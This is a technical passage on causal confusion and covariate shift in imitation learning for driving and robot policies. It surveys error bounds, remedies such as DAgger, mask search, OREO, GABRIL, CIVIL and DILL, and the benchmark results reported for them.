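With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 1, the cloning bound allows an extra cost of 100 and the interactive bound an extra cost of 1. A 100-step task can't cost more than 100, so the cloning bound doesn't rule out complete failure. An error rate of 1% means an average of one error per expert run. If that error always comes at the first step, a policy that never recovers fails on all 100 steps. If the errors are spread evenly over the run, a policy that never recovers fails on about 37 steps on average.

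The comparison of 100 with 1 overstates the advantage of interactive imitation, because ε has a different meaning in each bound. A learner that enters unfamiliar situations may find it harder to reach 1% error there than on the expert's route. The advantage also depends on whether the learner can recover from mistakes. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u is close to T and the two bounds are about the same.

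Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that cloning can do better than the T² bound suggests. They assume a deterministic expert that the policy class can represent, training with the usual logarithmic loss, and the same network at every time step. The number of demonstrations needed for a given total cost then grows in proportion to T rather than T², as in the older analysis. No interactive method can do better in general under these conditions. They note that practical complications such as misspecification, where the policy class does not contain the expert's policy, could change this.

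Their proof counts runs instead of frames. Until the learner and the expert first disagree, they produce the same run, so the share of runs with at least one disagreement is the same whoever is in control. Developers can use the same idea to score held-out recordings. The lamp rule gets 98% of frames right, but it makes an error at the start of every stop, so it gets no stop entirely right. A policy that brakes for pedestrians but errs in a random 3% of frames gets about 54% of stops entirely right (0.97²⁰). Scoring by stop therefore correctly ranks this policy above the lamp rule, which would win if scored by frame. Scoring by stop only works if the recordings contain the telltale frames.

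Imitation can go much worse than the T² bound suggests when actions are continuous, as with steering angles. A learned steering angle almost never matches the expert's exactly, so ε is close to 1. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) measured error by distance instead, and proved that for some systems the error of any smooth, deterministic learned policy grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert is smooth and the system dampens disturbances. The result doesn't apply if the expert's data are spread widely enough. More complex policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can also avoid the problem.

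### Three regimes and a correction that uses a simulator

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by whether the policy class contains the expert's policy and whether the expert visits every situation the learner will visit. They express the second of these as a density ratio, which is how often the learner encounters a situation divided by how often the expert does. C is the largest value of this ratio.

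In the easy regime, the policy class contains the expert's policy, so more data and a sufficiently large network can bring the error close to zero. In the hard regime, it doesn't, and the learner reaches situations that the expert never visited, so C is infinite and the learner needs new labels from the expert. Spencer and colleagues call the middle case the Goldilocks regime. Some error is unavoidable there, but C is finite, and the extra cost of cloning is at most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller. With the numbers used above and C = 20, the bound is 20.

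ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) is designed for the Goldilocks regime and needs a simulator but no new labels.

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record the situations it encounters.
2. Estimate the density ratio for each situation in the expert's demonstrations.
3. Multiply the policy's error on each demonstration frame by that ratio.
4. Add these weighted errors to those from earlier rounds, retrain the policy on all of them, and repeat.

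Suppose the lamp rule controls the car in a simulator where each pedestrian stays for 20 frames whether or not the car stops. The lamp never comes on, so 200 frames in 1,000 now have a pedestrian ahead and a dark lamp, up from 10 in the recording. Each of those ten recorded frames gets a weight of 20, and frames with a lit lamp get a weight of zero. The lamp rule's weighted error rises from 2% to 10 × 20 / 1,000 = 20%, which equals its error rate when it controls the car. Retraining therefore pushes the policy towards relying on the pedestrian input, without anyone specifying which input is the cause. Reweighting would not work if the recording had no frames with a pedestrian ahead and a dark lamp.

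The extra cost with ALICE is at most uT(ε + γ), where ε is the weighted error and γ is the error in the estimated ratios. In the example above, the bound is 2 if both errors are 0.01. Large ratios are hard to estimate, so in practice Spencer and colleagues often shrink the weights towards equality. Another version of ALICE is designed to make the learner's next situation resemble the expert's, which requires the learner to be able to recover from a mistake in one step. Spencer and colleagues give an example where recovery takes k steps and ALICE can do as badly as cloning, while interactive labelling keeps the extra cost near kTε.

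### What the benchmarks can settle

Spencer and colleagues also found that plain cloning solves many of the usual test tasks. When trained on 25 expert runs, cloning had average scores over seven random seeds of 500 on CartPole (expert 500), −107.8 on MountainCar (expert −99.6) and 3,258 on Hopper (expert 3,554). The largest gap was on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, where cloning scored 3,353 and the expert 4,186, but the scores varied widely.

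Adding the previous action as an input did little harm on MountainCar (the score was −105.4), although de Haan and colleagues had found causal confusion in that task. On the walking robot Walker2d, it lowered the average score from 5,349 to 4,451, again with a wide spread. Spencer and colleagues report that, with stronger optimisation and different networks, cloning gave reasonable results where others had found it weak. This supports their view that thin data or a poor fit caused many of the earlier failures, and it agrees with de Haan and colleagues' finding that more demonstrations sometimes close the gap. But these tasks give the policy a short list of numbers that describes the whole situation, so we can learn little from them about camera images or missing information. Cloning also did too well on these tasks for ALICE to improve on it, so the support for ALICE is mainly theoretical.

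### Finding the fault in practice

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) divides the gap between learner and expert into three parts: imperfect training, too few demonstrations, and misspecification. A developer can vary the training time, the amount of data and the size of the network one at a time and see whether rollouts improve. If the training error stays high through all these changes, the expert probably either used information that the policy doesn't receive or acted partly at random. The developer can't tell which from the error rate alone, and has to find out what the expert could see.

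When data leave out information the expert used, a very bad policy can still fit them. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which an expert goes to place B or place C, depending on a context that the recordings omit. If each context occurs half the time, a policy that always goes to the wrong place produces the same mix of records as the expert.

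Comparing failed rollouts with successful ones can also mislead. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf, vertically if another book lay on top and horizontally otherwise. In the demonstrations, a white background was correlated with the horizontal pull. With a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. A method that compared failed and successful states identified the stacked book as the cause, because every test had the white background and it therefore could not distinguish failures from successes. A different method traced the failures to the demonstrations that combined a white background with a horizontal pull, and rebalancing the data raised success to 84%.

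The table lists the most likely fault for each pattern, but a policy can have several faults at once.

| Observation | Likely fault | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts improve when the developer removes or edits one input, although held-out error does not fall | Wrong cue | Remove the cue, rebalance the data, or find the true causes by intervention |
| Rollouts improve steadily with more demonstrations | Thin data | Collect more, especially moments when the cue and the right action disagree |
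| Training error falls with a larger network or longer training | Network too small or poorly trained | Improve the network or the training |
| Training error stays high whatever the network and amount of data, and the expert could see something the policy can't | Missing information | Record the variable, or use a method designed for experts who know more |
| Held-out error is low, but the policy drifts into situations that are rare in the demonstrations | Covariate shift with a finite density ratio | Reweight the demonstrations with a simulator |
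| Held-out error is low, but the policy drifts into situations that the demonstrations lack | Covariate shift with an infinite density ratio | Get expert labels for the learner's own situations |
| The policy rarely errs even in its own rollouts, but one error ruins the run | Task without recovery (u close to T) | Reduce errors at the critical steps, or make recovery possible |

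## Finding the true cues by intervention and expert queries

If the demonstrations contain too few moments when following a cue would lead to the wrong action, a developer can create more by letting the policy act and make mistakes, asking the expert new questions, or having the expert demonstrate the task from unusual starting points. Each option requires access to the environment, the expert, or both, which recordings alone don't provide.

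### One network for every candidate policy

De Haan and colleagues' remedy starts with n input features, an unknown subset of which caused the expert's actions. A mask G, which is a list of n zeros and ones, describes each candidate subset: 1 keeps a feature and 0 hides it. Thirty features already give about a billion masks, so de Haan and colleagues train a single network f that covers all 2ⁿ of them:

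π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication feature by feature, so hidden features become zero. The network also receives the mask, which distinguishes a hidden feature from one whose value is zero. During training, the masks are random, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the remaining features. After training, feeding in any mask gives the policy for that mask.

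Many of these policies may fit the recordings equally well, so the second stage uses new evidence to search among the masks. If the developer can run policies and score each run, the search works as follows.

1. Draw a mask, with all masks equally likely at first.
2. Run its policy for one episode and record the return R, which is the total reward.
3. Fit R ≈ b + w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ to all the runs so far by linear regression.
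4. Draw the next mask, keeping feature i with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−wᵢ/τ)). A larger τ makes the draws more random.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the features with positive weights.

Here is an example with three features and invented returns. The return is the number of pedestrians, out of ten, that the car stops for.

| Pedestrian | Speed | Lamp | Return (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
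| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In this balanced set of runs, a feature's weight is the average return with it minus the average return without it. The weights are 6 − 0 = 6 for the pedestrian, 5 − 1 = 4 for speed and 1 − 5 = −4 for the lamp, so the search would keep the first two and hide the lamp. With τ = 4, the next draw keeps the pedestrian with probability 82%, speed with 73% and the lamp with 27%. The best mask has a 44% chance of being drawn, compared with 12.5% at the start.

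The regression makes large searches feasible because it estimates only 31 numbers for 30 features. But it assumes that the features' contributions are additive. Suppose the other four masks have returns of 8 (pedestrian alone), 2 (all three features), 0 and 0. A fit to all eight runs gives speed a weight of only 0.5, because speed is useless to a policy that can't detect pedestrians. A little noise in the returns could make that weight negative. Later rounds partly correct this by drawing more masks that include the pedestrian.

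### Asking the expert instead

If nobody can score the runs but the expert is still available, the developer can search with expert queries.

1. Run a mixture of the masked policies and record the situations they reach.
2. Measure how much the policies disagree in each situation, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between each policy's action probabilities and those of the mixture.
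3. Ask the expert what to do in the situations with the most disagreement.
4. Fit the weights as before, but score each mask by how well its policy predicts the expert's answers.

In step 4, a lower prediction error has to count as a higher score. (The published pseudocode regresses the error itself, so anyone implementing it needs to reverse the sign.)

In the brake-light example, the pedestrian policy and the lamp policy disagree when a pedestrian is ahead and the lamp is dark. One expert answer in that situation is enough to tell them apart. More queries about an empty road with a dark lamp don't help because both policies choose the same action there.

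### How well the search worked

On MountainCar and Hopper, the search by execution found the correct masks and, after tens of episodes, came close to the reward of a policy trained without the misleading input. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. Expert queries recovered only part of the lost reward on these two tasks.

For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Search by execution then matched the policy trained on compressed images without the previous action in Pong and UpNDown, and it improved on the confounded policy in Enduro. Expert queries were ineffective on Atari. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward, which seems plausible for games where a few frames decide the score.

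A developer who has a reward and a simulator could also use ordinary reinforcement learning. The mask search has an advantage because the network has already learned how to act through cloning, so the runs are needed only to find which features it should use. The search also needs only one total score per run. But as with the removal test, a wrong cue lowers the score only if it misleads the policy during those runs.

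### Why separate features are the weak assumption

A mask can only remove whole inputs. Suppose p stands for the pedestrian and l for the lamp, but the network receives x₁ = p + l and x₂ = p − l. Recovering p takes both inputs, since p = (x₁ + x₂)/2, but l can also be recovered from them, so no mask can hide the lamp and keep the pedestrian. Features that avoid this kind of mixing are called disentangled.

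De Haan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar by mixing the inputs with a fixed random rotation. After 30 episodes of search by execution, the reward was −145 with mixed inputs and −137 with separate ones. After 20 expert queries, it was −165 with mixed inputs and −140 with separate ones. These losses are moderate, but the task has only three inputs. For images, they relied on a β-VAE, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and is trained so that each number represents a separate aspect of it. This training does not guarantee that the network represents the pedestrian and the lamp with different numbers.

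*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the method doesn't need disentangled features. It proves that the function from the true causes to the expert's action is well defined even if the features influence one another. The proof covers a lamp that depends on the pedestrian, but not an input that contains both the lamp and the pedestrian.

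Their experiment is more encouraging than the proof. A simulated robot had to pass a red cube from one arm to the other, and six irrelevant cubes lay on the table in every demonstration. When Chen and colleagues removed those cubes, the ordinary policy's success rate dropped from 89% to 23%. A version with random masks and 50 search episodes dropped from 96% to 82%. With a randomly chosen mask instead of the best one found, success without the extra cubes was 48%, so the search helped.

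However, the search probably didn't identify the true causes. The mask had 153,600 entries, and 50 returns can't determine that many weights. The search may just have found a mask that happened to work well.

### DAgger: labels for the learner's own situations

Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to train a policy on the situations its own actions lead to. DAgger avoids the problem of separating features because it doesn't look for the causes.

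1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record every situation it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of these situations with the right action.
4. Add the labels to all the earlier data and retrain.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions, because a poor policy may otherwise spend most of its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

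Suppose the car follows the lamp rule for 1,000 frames and never brakes. The expert then assigns the label "brake" to the 200 of those frames that show a pedestrian and a dark lamp. Adding the new frames to the original 1,000 raises the lamp rule's errors from 20 to 220, and its error rate from 2% to 11%. Unlike reweighting, querying the expert works even if the lamp matched the driver's action in every frame of the original recording.

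The guarantee requires unlimited runs per round and suitable losses. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies then has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant. T and u mean the same as in the earlier bounds, but ε is now the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected. If the expert uses information that the learner lacks, ε may stay large however many labels the expert provides. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also cautions that such bounds don't guarantee good performance with finite data.

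The main drawback is how much of the expert's time this takes. In the example above, each round takes 1,000 labels. De Haan and colleagues found that DAgger needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach rewards comparable to those of a policy trained without the misleading input. The policy also has to be run while it still makes mistakes, which is a serious problem if it can only be tested on a public road.

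### Corrections in current robot learning

In robotics, the expert now often takes over after something goes wrong and finishes the task, instead of labelling every frame. *RePO-VLA* (2026) calls this "DAgger-style" to distinguish it from the original algorithm. Developers should leave the actions that led to the failure out of the expert data, or the policy learns to imitate its own mistakes.

In *DreamVLA*, Park, Rasyad and colleagues (2026) compared such corrections with an equal number of ordinary demonstrations. They trained a vision-language-action model to control a simulated humanoid robot. The expert was a second policy with access to the full simulator state. One version of the model learned from 200 demonstrations and 600 successful corrections, collected over three rounds, and the other learned from 800 demonstrations. Each success rate comes from 100 attempts.

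| Task | 200 demonstrations | 800 demonstrations | 200 demonstrations and 600 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Open a drawer | 51% | 54% | 60% |
| Press a button | 59% | 57% | 69% |
| Walk and pick up an object | 0% | 0% | 18% |

Quadrupling the number of demonstrations made almost no difference, while corrections let the policy do two tasks it couldn't do before. The gains on the drawer and the button are small enough that chance could explain them. The experiment shows that the kind of data matters, but Park and colleagues didn't test whether the original policy was following a wrong cue. It may instead never have learned to recover from a poor grasp. The expert was software, so the corrections took no human time.

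When the expert is a person, someone has to decide when to call for help. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) automates this decision with a general model that estimates from video how far a task has progressed. The robot hands over control if the estimated progress drops sharply or stops increasing. On four simulated tasks, this rule distinguished failed runs from successful ones with a balanced accuracy of at least 96% at its best settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that trigger a request and the share of successes that don't. Across eight simulated and real tasks, the policies improved as they learned from the corrections.

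The rule triggers only after a failure affects progress, which is acceptable when a robot drops a towel but too late when a car fails to brake. It also can't detect a policy that succeeds by following a wrong cue that is still reliable.

People can also say directly which features matter. In *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026), people teach a car in a racing game through demonstrations and instructions such as "stay within the grey track". A language model turns the instructions into a policy with few connections between named features, and the demonstrations set the strength of each connection. In a study with 34 people, those who could give instructions used 44% less demonstration data than those who could only demonstrate, and the two groups' policies were about equally fast under normal conditions. The policies taught with instructions were faster on unfamiliar tracks, from awkward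 starting positions and with noisy controls.

Zhu and colleagues didn't plant a misleading cue, so their study is only indirect evidence about causal confusion. The policy received measurements such as speed and the position of the road. If it received camera images instead, a developer would first have to extract features that people can name.

### Randomising where the expert starts

The expert may be willing to give more demonstrations but not to correct the learner. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this case that needs neither expert queries nor a reward.

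1. Train a β-VAE on images from random behaviour to get a list of features.
2. Set the starting state at random, with every possible state having some chance, and record the expert from there. Repeat this many times.
3. For each feature, look for a state variable that is statistically dependent both on that feature in the first image and on one of the expert's actions within the next few steps.
4. If no state variable passes both tests, mask the feature.
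5. Train the policy by cloning, using the remaining features.

Suppose a developer places a car at random distances from a pedestrian. The distance affects both the pedestrian's size in the first image and how soon the driver brakes, so the method keeps size as a feature. If the lamp's initial setting is unrelated to the starting state, the method masks it. Later images would be less useful because the driver's earlier actions have by then linked almost all the features.

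With unlimited demonstrations, the method is guaranteed, almost surely, not to mask a feature that influences the expert. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the expert reacts in the same way throughout a run and uses only features that reflect the underlying state. The method may still leave a misleading feature unmasked. For example, a reflection of the pedestrian in a shop window would pass both tests even if the driver never looked at it. Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that with a randomised start, the method still masks every misleading feature it would otherwise have masked, and sometimes masks more.

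The method was tested on two simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (1,000 expert runs) and moving a two-jointed arm to a target (2,000 expert runs). In both, a coloured mark in the image revealed the previous action. The masked policies did much better than ordinary cloning and approached the results of covering the mark by hand. A gap remained on the arm task, probably because the β-VAE didn't separate the features perfectly.

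These tests were favourable to the method because Pfrommer and colleagues set the mark at random at the first step, where there is no previous action. The method also requires measurements of the state and control over where each run starts, so it can't repair a dataset already collected in the ordinary way.

### Making better use of a fixed log

Active sampling gives rare examples in an existing log more influence during training, but it adds no new evidence. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) train several value networks on the same log and measure how much the networks disagree about one action's advantage over the alternatives. They then sample the steps with the most disagreement more often. Another version favours steps where the network's value estimate has a large error.

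In a small traffic simulation, a yellow tile lit up whenever the vehicle in front was stopped. Following the tile was optimal for 98% of the data. With ordinary sampling, the agent needed about four times as many training steps as one trained without the tile. Active sampling removed most of that delay. In a maze task, the goal was in the top-right corner in 6,000 recorded runs and in a random place in another 200. With active sampling, the agent needed half as many training steps to match the best result from ordinary sampling, but the final results were similar.

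The gain was larger in the racing game Enduro with the previous action shown on screen. Active sampling earned about 40% more reward there, and it did better with 70% of the data than ordinary sampling did with all of it. However, Gupta and colleagues chose Enduro because it showed the problem consistently, and only a few of the 20 Atari games they tried showed it at all.

Active sampling can draw the 20 telltale frames in the brake-light recording more often, but it can't help if those frames are missing. Large errors may also come from random outcomes that the model can't learn to predict, in which case the second version wastes training on noise.

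### Choosing a method

| What the developer has | Method to try | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A safe place to run policies and a score for each run | Mask search by execution | Separate features, and runs in which the wrong cue fails |
| An expert who can answer a few questions, and a safe place to run policies | Mask search by expert query | Separate features, and expert agreement that tracks success |
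| An expert who can label or correct many runs, and a safe place for mistakes | DAgger or DAgger-style corrections | The learner has the information it needs to act correctly |
| People who can explain the task | A policy built from their instructions | Inputs that people can name |
| Control over starting states, and an expert who can demonstrate from them | Initial-state interventions | Measured states and separate features |
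| Only a log with rewards | Active sampling | Examples in the log that contradict the wrong cue |

If the first and third rows both apply, the mask search usually takes less effort to try when the inputs are a short list of measurements. DAgger is safer for camera images because it doesn't depend on separating the features.

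## Weakening wrong cues through training data and training objectives

Some developers have recordings but no simulator, no safe place to run an unfinished policy and no expert to question. They can still edit the recordings, add information to them, or change the training objective. A small regression problem shows why these changes are needed even when the policy already fits the recordings well.

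### Why a perfect fit leaves the choice open

Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, describe a person who teaches a robot arm to pick up a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to reach for the cup, or for the place beside the bowl. In the linear version, a matrix M holds the recorded inputs, one row per moment, and the teacher's true weights W* give the actions U = MW*. If some non-zero V satisfies MV = 0, then the weights

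Ŵ = W* + V

fit the recordings perfectly too, since MŴ = MW* = U.

For example, let c and b be the positions of the cup and the bowl, in centimetres from where each stood in the first demonstration. The teacher moves the gripper to c, so W* = (1, 0). The bowl moves with the cup, so b = c in every row. Adding V = (−t, t) to W* therefore changes no predictions on the demonstrations, and the weights (1 − t, t) have zero error there for any t. If someone later moves the cup 20 cm and leaves the bowl where it is, the gripper misses by 20t cm. Least squares doesn't determine t. The pseudoinverse, a standard way to pick one solution, gives the smallest weights, so t = 0.5 and the gripper misses by 10 cm.

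Only an exact linear relationship between inputs has this effect, although Dai and colleagues write that any correlation does. With a correlation ρ below 1, least squares still has a single best answer, but the variance of each estimated weight is multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.99 that factor is about 50, so the robot needs about 50 times as many demonstrations for the same precision. At ρ = 1, no number of demonstrations is enough, and something other than the fit has to determine the value of t.

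### Hiding whole objects at random

If the developer knows which cue is wrong, the simplest remedy is to hide it during training. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives an example from Pong, where a cloned policy learned to rely on the displayed score and played badly when the score was hidden. A policy trained on images without the score played well even when the score was visible.

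The same paper introduced OREO, an early method for cases where nobody knows the cue in advance.

1. Train a network to compress each image into a grid of cells and describe each cell with one of 512 codes. Cells that show similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes.
2. For each training image, flip a coin for every code. On tails, blank out all the cells with that code.
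3. Train the policy to predict the expert's action from the remaining cells.

Ordinary dropout also blanks out parts of the network's input at random, but it drops each unit independently. Suppose a lamp covers six cells and the drop probability is one half. Ordinary dropout removes all six cells in only 1 of 64 images, so some of the lamp nearly always remains in the input. If the six cells share a code, OREO hides the whole lamp in half the images, and the policy has to learn to predict braking without it.

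This works only if the codes separate the cue from the cause. OREO also has no information about which is which. If the pedestrian and the lamp have one code each, a quarter of the images show only the pedestrian and another quarter show only the lamp. In the lamp-only images, training still rewards braking for the lamp. OREO therefore spreads the policy's reliance over all the objects. In the linear example, hiding each input half the time gives the cup and the bowl equal weights.

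The main test used 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on screen. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player, OREO's mean score was 105.6%, compared with 91.7% for DropBlock (which blanks out square patches), 79.0% for dropout and 73.2% for plain cloning. The medians were much closer, at 51.2%, 49.8%, 47.4% and 44.1% in the same order, so a few games account for most of the difference in means. In a driving simulator, OREO raised the success rate on routes with one turn from 43% to 70%, while dropout reached 59%.

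### Recording what the expert paid attention to

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked while they played games or drove in a simulator. For each frame, they drew a map g with a bright spot at the point of gaze and fainter spots for the gaze in earlier and later frames. Training then minimises

L = L_BC + λ · ‖A − g‖² / M.

L_BC is the ordinary cloning loss, A is a map of how active the policy's last image layer is in each part of the image, M is the number of pixels, and λ weights the gaze term. The policy doesn't need gaze data when it acts.

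GABRIL assumes that the expert's gaze would stay the same if someone changed the wrong cue. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that the policy then ignores the cue, but only if the gaze map determines all the image features that the policy uses. That condition is too strong for a useful policy. A driver looks at a traffic light whether it is red or green, so a policy that met the condition couldn't tell the colours apart. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that the condition doesn't hold in practice, so the support for GABRIL comes from experiments.

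On 15 Atari games with the previous action on screen, GABRIL scored on average 27.1% higher than plain cloning, OREO 11.3% higher, and the two combined 29.3% higher. But in 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL with the previous action on screen still scored lower than plain cloning without it, so hiding a known cue usually works better than adding gaze data. In the driving simulator, GABRIL improved the driving score by about 8%. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested GABRIL in two games with gaze data for 20% of the recordings, and the results were reasonable. They did not design GABRIL to address copycat behaviour.

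In CIVIL, the teacher indicates directly what matters.

1. The teacher sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects and names relevant objects aloud during the demonstration.
2. Software blacks out everything else in the images. The policy learns from what remains, and some of its features have to match the markers' positions.
3. A second image network learns to produce the same features from the full images, so the robot needs no markers or spoken hints afterwards.

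The last step can bring back the original problem, because if the bowl is always beside the cup, the second network can infer the cup's position from the bowl. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend adding "play data" where possible. This consists of images of the objects in new arrangements, with the relevant objects marked but no demonstrated actions, and is easier to collect than full demonstrations.

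In one simulated task, the block was never in the centre of the table during the demonstrations. After training on 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked the block up from there, while every other method succeeded less than 20% of the time. Part of this advantage may come from CIVIL's use of play data with randomly placed objects, which only one other method used.

Dai and colleagues ran a study with ten people to test whether adding markers and speech to demonstrations is worth the extra effort. In five minutes, participants gave about 9 demonstrations with markers and speech, or about 11 without. The researchers then trained one policy on about seven minutes of pooled demonstrations of each kind. The CIVIL policy succeeded in more than 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for plain behavior cloning. The tests covered only nine arrangements of the objects, and eight of the ten participants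 had worked with robots before.

CIVIL relies on the teacher to name everything that matters. If the teacher looks at an indicator light but forgets to mention it, the software blacks it out, and the learner lacks information it needs instead of relying on a wrong cue.

### Listing the changes that should not matter

Marking objects by hand isn't practical for the huge collections of recordings used to train vision-language-action models. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces DILL, a method that starts from a list of visual changes that should not affect the robot's actions, such as a different viewpoint, background, lighting or image quality.

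1. Make altered copies of recorded clips by applying changes from the list.
2. Train a "task" encoder to give similar codes to two altered copies of the same clip, and a "domain" encoder to give similar codes to different clips altered in the same way. An extra term discourages the two codes from sharing information.
3. Train the policy to predict the task code of the next few moments from the current image and the instruction. Also train a second representation of the current image to carry as little of the domain code as possible.
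4. Choose actions from the predicted code and the second representation. The encoders are no longer needed when the robot acts.

Both encoders use a contrastive loss. If zᵢ is the code of one clip and zᵢ⁺ the code of its partner, the loss for that pair is

−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ⁺)/τ) ].

Here sim is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over all the partners in the training batch, and τ controls how strongly the loss penalises near matches with the wrong partners. The loss is small when a clip's code is much closer to its own partner's code than to the other partners' codes.

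Kim and colleagues tested DILL with a crossing test in which each group of tasks had its own range of viewpoints in training.

| Training method | Success on training pairs | Success on crossed pairs | Crossed runs that followed the viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 68% | 0% | 73% |
| Cloning with altered clips | 82% | 2% | 69% |
| Altered clips, predicting ordinary video features | 76% | 0% | 65% |
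| DILL without predicting the future | 50% | 62% | 3% |
| Full DILL | 66% | 58% | 5% |

Adding altered clips to the training data made little difference on crossed pairs. Separating the task code from the domain code produced the large improvement, while predicting the future mainly helped on the training pairs. On a real robot, DILL raised success on crossed pairs of colour and viewpoint from 29.7% to 80.2%. It also raised success from 64.0% to 82.0% under visual changes that were not on the list, such as moving backgrounds and cast shadows.

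Kim and colleagues also tested DILL on the benchmark from *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which changes seven aspects of the LIBERO tasks: camera viewpoint, lighting, background, image noise, object layout, the robot's starting position and the wording of the instruction. They report that, among models without a wrist camera, DILL averaged 69.1% success over the first four changes, 11.4 points above the strongest other model in their comparison. Over all seven, DILL scored 50.8%, below the 55.8% of OpenVLA-OFT. With reworded instructions, it succeeded only 2.9% of the time.

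A high score on reworded instructions wouldn't prove that a model follows them, since Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one part of LIBERO with no instruction. But a score of 2.9% is a serious weakness for a robot that people are supposed to instruct in their own words.

Adding a wrist camera can help as much as changing the training objective. In Fei and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT averaged 57.2% on the four visual changes without a wrist camera and 78.7% with one. More recent models in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) and *RoboSeed* (2026) average about 86%, but they differ from DILL in more than the training objective, so this isn't a direct comparison. On changes of camera viewpoint, DILL's 68.4% is about the same as their 69.7% and 65.7%.

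### Making the instruction easier to use than the image

Gerigk and colleagues start from a different assumption: the instruction should determine the task, so the policy shouldn't have to guess it from the image. Their method, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the policy's visual features. The total loss is

L = L_action + w · L_task,

where L_task is the classifier's error and w is a weight. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce L_task, but reverses the sign of the gradient for the visual part of the policy, which therefore learns to make the classifier fail.

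The visual features still contain information about the task, since a new classifier trained afterwards could identify it. Gerigk and colleagues argue that the features keep changing during training, so the instruction becomes the more stable signal to learn from. The table shows their results with and without task scrubbing for the largest difference between viewpoints.

| Model | Success on crossed pairs | Crossed runs that followed the viewpoint | Success on training pairs |
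|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

For π0.5, scrubbing worked in two of three training runs, but in the third the policy still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time. In crossed runs of the real-robot task with the coloured cups and the blue towel, SmolVLA-V1 went from 0% to 100% success, but each condition had only one training run.

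Gerigk and colleagues also tried directly penalising the policy's attention to the image. This worked for the SmolVLA models, but π0 still followed the viewpoint in 68% of crossed runs. A network's attention to an input is therefore an unreliable measure of how much that input affects its actions.

Task scrubbing is hard to tune without rollouts. The best weight w ranged from 0.5 to 12 across models on LIBERO, and Gerigk and colleagues chose it partly by success in crossed runs. They suggest that measuring how much the instruction affects the network's internal activity could guide the choice without rollouts, but they haven't shown that this works. The method also needs task labels, and they tested it only with two tasks at a time.

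### Looking for what stays the same across environments

Recordings from several environments can reveal a wrong cue if it behaves differently in each. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) assumes that each observation x combines a state s, which the expert responds to, with noise η, which the expert ignores. The state must have the same distribution and work the same way in all environments, while the noise must differ between them.

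Their method trains a network to extract s from x. One part of the loss is lower when a classifier can't predict from s which environment the recording came from. Other parts make s predict the expert's action, make s and η together predict the next observation, and keep s and η independent. A final term discourages actions that would lead to observations unlike the expert's.

Bica and colleagues tested this on intensive-care records, where the policy predicted whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. They added an artificial cue that matched the doctors' decision 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other, and 80% in the test environment. A policy that learned to do the opposite of the cue would do well in training but badly in the test. The invariant method matched 85.5% of the doctors' decisions, compared with 78.3% for plain cloning. Adding a general-purpose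 invariance penalty to cloning and three other methods improved them little or not at all.

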